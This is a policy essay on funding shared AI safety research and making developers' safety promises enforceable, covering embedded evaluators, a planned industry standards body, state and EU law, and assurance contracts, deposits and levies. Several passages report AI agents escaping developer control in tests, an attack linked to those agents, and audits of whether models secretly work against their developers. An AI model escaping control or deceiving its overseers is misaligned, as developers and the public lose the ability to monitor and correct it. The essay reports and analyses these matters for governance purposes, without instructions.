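Judging payment rules by the share of promised money that arrives is unfair to formulas. Voluntary donors usually promise only what they mean to pay, whereas a formula also applies to governments that are poor, indifferent or at war. UNEP's Environment Fund, for example, is voluntary, and UNEP reports that donors paid between 92% and 99% of their pledges for each year from 2002 to 2005.

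Binding or agreed shares often do worse. The UN climate convention uses a formula to set contributions to its core budget. At the end of 2025, Afghanistan owed €20,743, more than ten years' contributions at the current rate (UNFCCC, 2026), and Algeria was about two years behind. Arrears under the global tobacco treaty are so persistent that its secretariat wrote a report on how to reduce them, *Payment of Assessed Contributions and measures to reduce Parties in arrears* (WHO FCTC Secretariat, 2025). The Montreal Protocol has a separate small fund for its running costs, and in April 2026 members owed it $5.3 million, almost a full year's contributions. Most of that was for 2026, but $1.6 million dated from earlier years (UNEP, 2026).

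A formula is more useful for settling who should pay and how much, before anyone can wait for the others to go first. Even a non-binding formula can do some of this. UNEP approved a scale of suggested contributions in 2002, and the number of countries that pledged to its Environment Fund rose from 86 that year to 121 in 2003. But the amount pledged rose by only 2%, because the newcomers were mostly small and the fifteen largest donors still gave more than nine-tenths of the money. By 2005, the number of countries had fallen back to 96. A fund with six rich companies as its likely payers would depend far more on what the largest ones did than on how many joined.

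A fixed date for new contributions also helps, since donors have to decide even in a year without an emergency. The open-source funds had no such date and had to restart fundraising after each scare. But a fixed date doesn't guarantee large contributions. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, also raises money in regular rounds. Its April 2026 round raised $3.9 billion, the lowest total in 20 years, from a smaller group of donors, according to NRDC.

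The most consistent feature of the steadier funds is that the payers needed what they were buying. European governments needed shared pollution figures to negotiate with one another, and carmakers needed health research that their regulator would accept. Ozone donors could count the tonnes of chemicals their money removed. These payers might have kept paying under a rather different formula, so the formulas probably explain less of the funds' steadiness than they first seem to.

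These examples also favor funds that succeeded. Most are well documented because they lasted, while a fund that ran out of money after two years leaves few records. The ozone fund belongs to perhaps the most successful environmental treaty ever, whose members have phased out more than 99% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Its donors may have kept paying because they could see the treaty working. If so, a new fund with no results yet could copy the formula and still struggle to collect contributions.

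## Audits, standards bodies and legal backing for company promises

Beyond a payment formula, promises about a company's conduct need someone to check compliance from inside the company and someone with the power to act on the findings. Evaluators working on the company's premises can do the checking, but only an industry body or a government could also punish a breach.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

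In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

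Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that on other subjects, Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

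METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed.

These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of removals. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier when Anthropic announced the scheme, so the strongest version of the pledge depended on one organisation.

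Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but lacks the examiners' authority. A bank can't choose or remove its examiners, and their agency can order it to change its conduct. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and if it finds that the company has broken a promise, it can tell the public but can't force Anthropic to act.

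### What readers of an evaluator's report can check

Even when auditors have the right to publish, the public can be left with little to examine. In November, METR released a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study was separate from the new embedded team's work, but METR also saw internal data and interviewed staff. The study found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

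METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing exactly what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This argument is reasonable, and it is supported by the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, in which knowing more about rivals' abilities usually made disaster more likely. But Anthropic acknowledges that the information is also commercially sensitive, and outsiders cannot tell which removals were made for safety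 and which for profit.

Readers therefore now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR has much less to gain from a reassuring answer. However, METR reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic could reduce this problem by showing the same evidence to a second evaluator, without revealing anything to its rivals.

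### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had already tried a more restrictive arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work under escort on devices that never left OpenAI's premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had made them remove, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

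On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for the first phase of a larger programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and separately assess its monitoring.
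- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the last of these is closer to consulting than to auditing. He quotes the terms of the other assessments in detail, and Apollo's are noticeably tighter than METR's at Anthropic.

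| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| What they see | Most of what internal risk teams see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Whom they may talk to | Staff in general, except about excluded subjects | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance; others with OpenAI's involvement |
| What the company can remove | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
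| What they can say about removals | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions |

OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo would have to find a record of this or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

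This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and an auditor should want better evidence than a casual remark. But OpenAI learns from a request for confirmation what an employee has said, and if the list of approved staff is short, it might easily guess which one.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

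OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz thinks it plausibly meets them. He also argues that it falls short of Altman's September pledge. That seems right, because someone who can talk only to approved staff and can't read the company's messages doesn't have much of an employee's access. However, the programme is new, and OpenAI could still widen access.

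### The dismissals at OpenAI

About six weeks before signing these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

According to the researchers' statements in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told Korbak it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

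OpenAI says its investigation confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It also says that nobody was fired for raising safety concerns, and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. Mowshowitz quotes these statements from the Wall Street Journal's report in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI later described a "significant breach of trust".

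Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published the details of what the three did. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have legal reasons for not describing the case. But if Korbak's account is accurate, neither he nor his remaining colleagues could have learned from his dismissal which contacts with METR were allowed.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with METR, but OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR in November. The list of approved staff may protect the people on it, since OpenAI could hardly object to a conversation it had authorised, but it does not protect anyone else.

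California's law on frontier AI protects only employees who work on the most serious risks, and only if they report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate it. The list does not include external evaluators. Legislators could add evaluators who have signed a confidentiality agreement, which would make embedded evaluation more useful with little risk to the companies' secrets.

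### A Standards Authority modelled on brokers

Each of these evaluators negotiated its own terms, and none had an agreed standard to check the companies against. An industry body could provide one. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

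In late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were still planning a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the companies had first wanted a body under federal supervision, but a draft executive order did not win enough support in the Trump administration.

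*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, describes the plan more fully. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and clarify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. That clarification could settle the disputes over what the 2023 White House commitments require.

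The organisers had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, already does some of this testing. The organisers had considered Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, as a scientific adviser, though they had not yet approached everyone on their list. If she accepted, she would be advising the body that decides whether METR qualifies as an auditor, so she would have to stay out of that decision or leave METR.

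### What FINRA has that the authority lacks

The companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers, the firms that buy and sell shares for customers.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Undecided |
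| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans from the industry | Not announced |
| Supervising agency | Securities and Exchange Commission | None |

FINRA's examiners inspect brokers and can demand documents and testimony. If they find a breach, FINRA can settle with the broker or take the case to a hearing panel. A broker that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and then to a federal court. FINRA publishes disciplinary records in a free database, so customers can look up a broker before handing over money. In 2021 it fined the trading firm Robinhood $57 million for misleading customers and for outages that locked them out of their accounts.

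All of this depends on membership being compulsory. A broker can't escape a fine by resigning, because it would have to stop dealing with the public. An AI developer could leave the Standards Authority and keep selling its models, so the authority's strongest penalty would be expulsion, which would have the same weaknesses as in the chemical industry.

The supervising agency matters because self-regulators can fail too. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many popular shares on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at customers' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The association had to reform because the SEC could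 force it to. If large AI developers gained similar influence over the Standards Authority, no agency could intervene.

The authority could still be useful without these powers. A common definition of a reportable incident would make companies' disclosures comparable, and certified auditors would have a standard to check against. But the authority would need at least the option of reporting a bad assessment to a regulator, as the nuclear operators' institute can, and the plan does not include this.

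### The cartel objection

Competing companies that jointly decide how a product may reach the market must consider antitrust law. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. A rule that every model must pass six months of tests, for instance, would cost Google very little relative to its revenue but might ruin a small rival.

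Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers can coordinate on safety standards. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

One reply is that the standards would apply only to the most capable models. 李 reports that the organisers did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. This makes the charge that the standards shut out small rivals less convincing, but it also means Meta could at first benefit from a safer industry's reputation without having to meet the standards.

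A better reply would be to let a public agency approve the rules. Most of FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and outsiders can comment on them first. Agency review also gives self-regulators some protection in court. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a nonmember Texas dealer and had refused to explain why. The exchange lost partly because no agency had the power to review its actions. A Standards Authority without government oversight would be in a similar position if it refused to certify a rival's auditor or recommended against a rival's model. The companies' original plan for federal supervision was therefore better for competition as well as for enforcement.

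### California's SB 53

A law can penalize companies for breaking their promises, even if none of them agreed to the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does this for safety frameworks. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year.

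The framework has to cover, among other subjects, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects model weights, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

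The state receives more information than the public does. Companies publish a report with each new frontier model and may remove trade secrets from it, but they must keep the complete version for five years. They also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent.

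Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a company that departs from its own framework for up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids a company to make false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, unless it makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Breaking a framework promise had no set penalty in 2025 and now has a small one. At the rate Anthropic reported in May 2026, it earns $1 million in about eleven minutes. The embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably hurt a company more than the fine.

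The reporting duty also has gaps. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to escape control can also trigger a report, but only under further conditions, including that the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company could therefore lose control of its agents many times and argue that it had nothing to report.

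SB 53 does not require an outside audit, but Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits. A legal requirement stops a company from cancelling an audit because it dislikes the auditor's last report, which the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI don't prevent. The value of the audit still depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its own framework would catch broken promises but miss promises that commit the company to nothing meaningful.

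### The European code of practice

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers one of the most capable models in Europe to assess and reduce that model's serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its maker used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold.

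A company can show that it meets the law's requirements by signing the code and following it. Companies that don't sign have to show this some other way and can expect more questions. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both are still subject to the law, so staying out of the code gives a company less freedom than staying out of a purely voluntary scheme would.

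The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. It receives companies' frameworks and their reports on individual models, and can demand documents or evaluate a model itself. The safety chapter also requires signatories to bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where that helps reduce the risks.

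Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $47 billion, the maximum would be about $1.4 billion, about 1,400 times California's maximum for one violation. By the end of 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only a few months, so their effect on companies' conduct was still hard to judge.

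### Promises as advertising

Existing laws against deceiving the public can make almost any specific public promise a legal risk for the company that makes it. The FTC can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC was already looking into the AI industry when OpenAI paused training in September 2026.

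The FTC's power is seriously limited because it can usually obtain an order to stop a first deception, but not a fine. Large penalties come only if the company then breaks the order. Facebook agreed to such an order after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises. The order became final in 2012, and in 2019 the company paid $5 billion for violating it. With a delay that long, an AI company may have replaced its models many times before the first fine.

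State law can move faster. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that, while OpenAI assured the public that it tested its agents under strict controls, it missed or ignored signs that they had escaped.

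OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has ruled on the claims.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, although it had told the public about only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, less than seven weeks before it sued. If the numbers are right, investigators with legal powers quickly learned of about three times as many incidents as the company had chosen to make public. However, the two figures may rest on different definitions of an incident, which a trial would have to establish.

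Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. But courts sometimes count every misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order, which would probably matter more than the penalties.

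### When penalties make companies promise less

All of these laws may lead companies to promise less, because a company cannot be punished for breaking a promise it never made.

Suppose a company gains 3 units of goodwill by promising to publish its test results before every release, and expects a 10% chance that it will one day have to break the promise. If the penalty for breaking it is 20 units, the expected loss is 2, so the company still makes the promise. If the penalty is 50, the expected loss is 5, so the company makes no promise. The higher penalty gives companies that do promise a stronger reason to keep their word, but fewer companies will promise anything. The result would resemble the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues describe.

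Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 made it punishable for companies to depart from their frameworks. That timing fits the theory that penalties discourage bold promises, but competition is at least as plausible an explanation. Companies still make bold promises despite the new penalties, as Altman did in September, although he made his in a public statement and not in OpenAI's framework.

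Minimum content rules are the usual answer. If the law requires every framework to cover thresholds, security and internal use, a company can't avoid liability by leaving them out. In the example above, a higher penalty can then only make the company more careful to comply.

Privacy policies show how far legal backing for company promises works. In the late 1990s, the FTC could pursue a US website for breaking its privacy policy, but most websites did not have to publish one, so a cautious lawyer might well have advised a client to promise nothing. Since 2004, California law has required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a policy listing the kinds of information they collect and the kinds of third parties they share it with. Privacy policies are now almost universal, but many permit nearly any use of the data because the law requires them to cover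 certain topics and leaves most of the substance to the company.

SB 53 has the same weakness, because a developer has to explain how it sets its thresholds but can set them so high that no model will ever reach them. The European code is stricter. It requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk and to cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory with a model above the EU's threshold could not leave out loss of control, as Cohere's framework does.

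SB 53 also lets companies weaken a framework after publishing it, as long as they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore loosen a rule on the day it would have blocked a release and justify the change a month later. A waiting period would help, such as applying a weaker rule only to models whose training began after the change. Companies could then still correct a bad rule, but could not loosen one to release a model that had just failed it.

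## Ways to make contributions to a shared fund dependable

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, but not the rules of a fund it shares with others. The fund's founders can write those rules so that a company is better off contributing than not.

Without such rules, a company in the five-company game gains 6 units by withholding its 10, whatever the others do. The table shows what one company ends up with under different rules.

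| Rule | Pays, and the other four pay | Holds back while the other four pay | Pays while the other four hold back | Holds back, as do the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 20 | 26 | 4 | 10 |
| Refund unless all five pay | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The same refund, plus a bonus of 1 | 20 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Deposit of 7, which a company loses if it holds back | 20 | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| An outside donor adds 2 units for each unit paid | 60 | 58 | 12 | 10 |

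In the last three rows, paying beats holding back whatever the others do.

### Refunds unless all five pay

The cheapest rule is to return all the money unless every company pays. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains why this helps, using the example of a town that needs a dike to stop a flood. A resident may refuse to work on the dike because they expect too few others to help, which would waste their effort, or because they expect enough others to build it without them. The refund removes the risk of waste. Requiring all five companies to pay prevents free riding, because the fund stops if any company holds back. If the other four have paid, the last company gets 20 by paying and 10 by holding back.

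But the outcome in which the fund never starts is also stable. If two companies refuse, neither can start the fund by signing alone, and everyone stays at 10 units. Signing also has costs, such as lawyers' time. If signing costs 0.5 units, a company should sign only if it sees more than a 5% chance that all the others will, since it would gain 10 units if the fund succeeds. Even with this low threshold, a company that is sure a rival will refuse has no reason to sign, and its refusal gives the rival a reason to refuse too.

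The companies may also be tempted to waive the rule. Suppose four have paid and the fifth refuses. The four would have 10 each if the money were returned, but 16 each if the project went ahead without the fifth, so they will want to go ahead. If the fifth company expects this, it will refuse to pay and end up with 26. The administrator therefore needs instructions that nobody can change after the first payment.

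Tabarrok limits his analysis to goods with a natural size, such as a bridge or a lighthouse. Safety research has no natural size. A fund with 40 units can do most of what a fund with 50 can, so a threat to cancel it if it falls short is hard to believe. The threat would be more credible for a project that is useless when half finished, such as a secure facility for testing models.

A threshold of four companies would prevent any single company from vetoing the fund. But in the stable result, four companies pay and end up with 16 units each, while the one that stays out ends up with 26, so every company would prefer to be the one that stays out.

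### A bonus if the fund fails to start

Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract addresses the fear that others will refuse to sign. If too few companies sign, the ones that signed get their money back plus a bonus. With a bonus of 1, a company that signs ends up with 20 if all the others sign and 11 if they don't, compared with 10 if it refuses. Even a company that expects the fund to fail should sign, to collect the bonus.

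If the contract works, nobody receives the bonus, but somebody has to guarantee it. At most four companies could claim it, so the guarantee is 4 units. In Tabarrok's model, an entrepreneur provides the guarantee and can profit by charging for the public good. For an AI safety fund, the guarantor would more likely be a foundation or a government. A fund that asked five developers for $10 million each and offered a 10% bonus would need a guarantee of $4 million. The developers could hardly provide it themselves, because getting them to pay for the bonus would be the same problem as getting them to pay into the fund.

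The guarantee is cheap only if the guarantor has judged the companies correctly. A company that considers the research worth less than its price will refuse, and the guarantor then owes the other four their bonus. Tabarrok also studies the case where no participant knows how much the others value the good. In one example, each participant's value is equally likely to be anything from zero to a maximum, and the good costs nothing to produce. With five participants, the most profitable contract requires three to accept, and it succeeds only half the time.

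*Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, argues that dominant assurance contracts will not raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who all value the good above some minimum. Five developers are easier to study than thousands of strangers, but each has a reason to understate its interest in order to get a lower price.

Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports that dominant assurance contracts increased the provision of public goods in a laboratory experiment by Cason and Zubrickas. Tabarrok, who invented the contracts, has since run experiments with the same two economists, and he writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the bonuses work. Tests by other people would be more convincing. Neither of the two main AI safety funds offers such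 a bonus.

Tabarrok adds that signing is the better choice at any threshold if only signers can use the good. An AI fund could give its new tests to paying companies first. Permanently withholding the tests from other developers would give those developers a stronger reason to pay but leave their models less well tested, which would defeat the fund's purpose.

### Deposits

A deposit has to cover the 10 × (1 − 2/5) = 6 units that a company gains by withholding its contribution. At exactly 6, the company has no preference either way, so the deposit should be slightly higher.

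The figure of 6 assumes that the company gets no benefit from the deposit it loses. If the fund spends a lost deposit on research, the company that failed to pay gets 0.4 of it back, like everyone else. It then loses only 0.6*D* on a deposit of *D*, so *D* has to be 10, as much as the contribution itself. Giving lost deposits to an unrelated charity would be better, because it would keep the figure at 6. Dividing them among the companies that paid would also do this, but those companies would then profit from every breach, so they should have no say in whether one occurred.

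Pledges over several years need larger deposits. Suppose each company promises 10 units a year for four years. A company that stops paying immediately while the others keep paying gains 6 units a year, or 24 in all. Its deposit has to start at 24 units, so the fund can return 6 units of the deposit after each payment.

A bank or another neutral agent should hold the money under written instructions. An association run by the payers would be a poor choice, since it would have to penalise its own members. If a company owes cash by a set date, a breach is easy to establish from the bank's records. The company might still claim that the fund had broken its own rules, or that free computing time should count as payment. The contract should name an arbitrator for such disputes, and the agent should keep the deposit until the company proves that it has paid, so that it can't recover its money by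 stalling. Signing such a contract makes the company's promise to pay legally binding.

The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects that bonds, insurance and similar tools assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible after a catastrophe. This is a good argument against relying on a bond to prevent an AI disaster, but it matters much less for a deposit that secures a payment to a research fund, because the loss from a missed payment is a known sum of money.

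### Matching payments

A government or foundation can instead add *s* units for every unit that a company pays. The fund then receives 1 + *s* units and doubles them, and the company gets back a fifth of the result. Paying is worthwhile if

(1 + *s*) × 2/5 ≥ 1, so *s* ≥ 1.5.

This is expensive for the donor, who has to add 75 units if all five companies pay their 10, or 60% of the fund. To raise $50 million from five developers, the donor would need $75 million, about twice what the Alignment Project has raised from all its backers. The cost also rises with the number of companies, because each gets a smaller share of the benefit. With ten companies and the same multiplier, the donor would have to add 4 units for every unit paid.

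The match is a good bargain for a donor that would have spent $75 million on this research anyway, since its money attracts another $50 million. It does not suit a government that wants developers to pay for dealing with the risks they create, because taxpayers would provide most of the fund. The match also rewards payments that companies would have made without it. The donor could match only increases over past giving, but companies that expected this would have a reason to give less beforehand.

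Offering a match only if all five companies pay would be much cheaper. If any one of them didn't pay, all five would lose the match, so even a small match would give each company a reason to pay. As with the carmakers' institute for health research, though, companies may pay less if the public money stops.

### A levy on revenue or computing power

An assessed levy takes a fixed share of some measure of a company's size. In the five-company game, a levy of 1 unit on everyone costs each company 1 and returns 2, so all five gain from a payment that none would have made alone. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $47 billion would raise $47 million a year, more than four times the amount the AI Safety Fund announced at its launch.

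If contributions were a share of profits, the fund would collect nothing from several of the most important developers. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Google and Meta would pay, although much of their profit comes from advertising.

Revenue is harder to understate than profit, but Google and Microsoft sell AI as part of other products. If an office software subscription includes an AI assistant, someone has to decide how much of the price counts as AI revenue, and the company will suggest a low figure.

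A levy could also apply to tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A bill in the US House of Representatives would tax them (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A flat charge per token would fall most heavily on the cheapest models. If it applied only to tokens sold to customers, it would also miss the models that companies use internally, which may be the most dangerous.

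A levy on computing power would cover AI that developers use internally as well as what they sell, and large data centres are hard to hide. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. A 0.1% levy on that would raise about $52 million a year, close to what a levy on revenue would raise. But developers could avoid the levy by renting chips abroad, and cloud companies and their customers could both be charged for the same chips.

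If companies can deduct their own safety work from what they owe, relabelled spending is a bigger problem than evasion. A developer that owed $47 million could relabel $47 million of existing work on spam filters as safety research and pay nothing. The fund should require cash and allow no deductions. Even then, a company could cut its internal safety budget by the amount of the levy, as in the crowding-out example with five companies. Requiring companies to publish their safety spending, using a common definition, would at least make such a cut visible.

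### New York's compulsory assessment

New York has already enacted a levy on frontier developers, though it funds oversight rather than research. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. The state will charge them "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the law. The clause does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or something else, and the choice could greatly affect the smaller companies.

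From January 2027, a developer may not build, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. The law covers models that operate even partly in the state, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the location of a company's headquarters alone does not determine whether the law applies. A developer therefore can't avoid the assessment just by moving its headquarters.

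The smaller sanctions, according to PolicyRisk, are a fine of $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure and the collection of unpaid assessments. A frontier developer would hardly notice the fine, but losing access to New York would be serious. It is uncertain how readily the state would go that far, since The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how it would act against companies that fail to register.

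The state has also set up a university centre to evaluate AI systems, with $55 million in donations and capital. Developers will have to pay for the oversight office for as long as the law requires it, but the centre may have to look for new money. European governments split the funding for their air-pollution work in much the same way, with assessed payments for monitoring and voluntary payments for research.

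### Proposals for a fixed safety share

The best-known proposal for AI would have each company spend a minimum share of its own research budget on safety. In an October 2023 paper, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use (Reuters, *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, 2023). That is one dollar for every two spent on other AI research. According to The Logic, Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one.

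The International Dialogues on AI Safety between Chinese and Western scientists also asked leading developers to commit a third of their budgets to safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion (IDAIS, 2023). At a later meeting in Venice, the scientists proposed global funds for safety and verification, with money from governments, philanthropists and companies (Fortune, 2024). These funds would be pooled, whereas a company that spends a third of its budget on safety keeps control of the money.

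A third of the research budget is also far more than any levy discussed here. A developer with a research budget of $9 billion would have to spend $3 billion on safety, about 64 times the $47 million in the revenue example. Developers would therefore have a strong incentive to define safety broadly. "Ethical use" could cover almost anything that makes a product more acceptable to customers, and training a chatbot to follow instructions improves both its safety and its sales.

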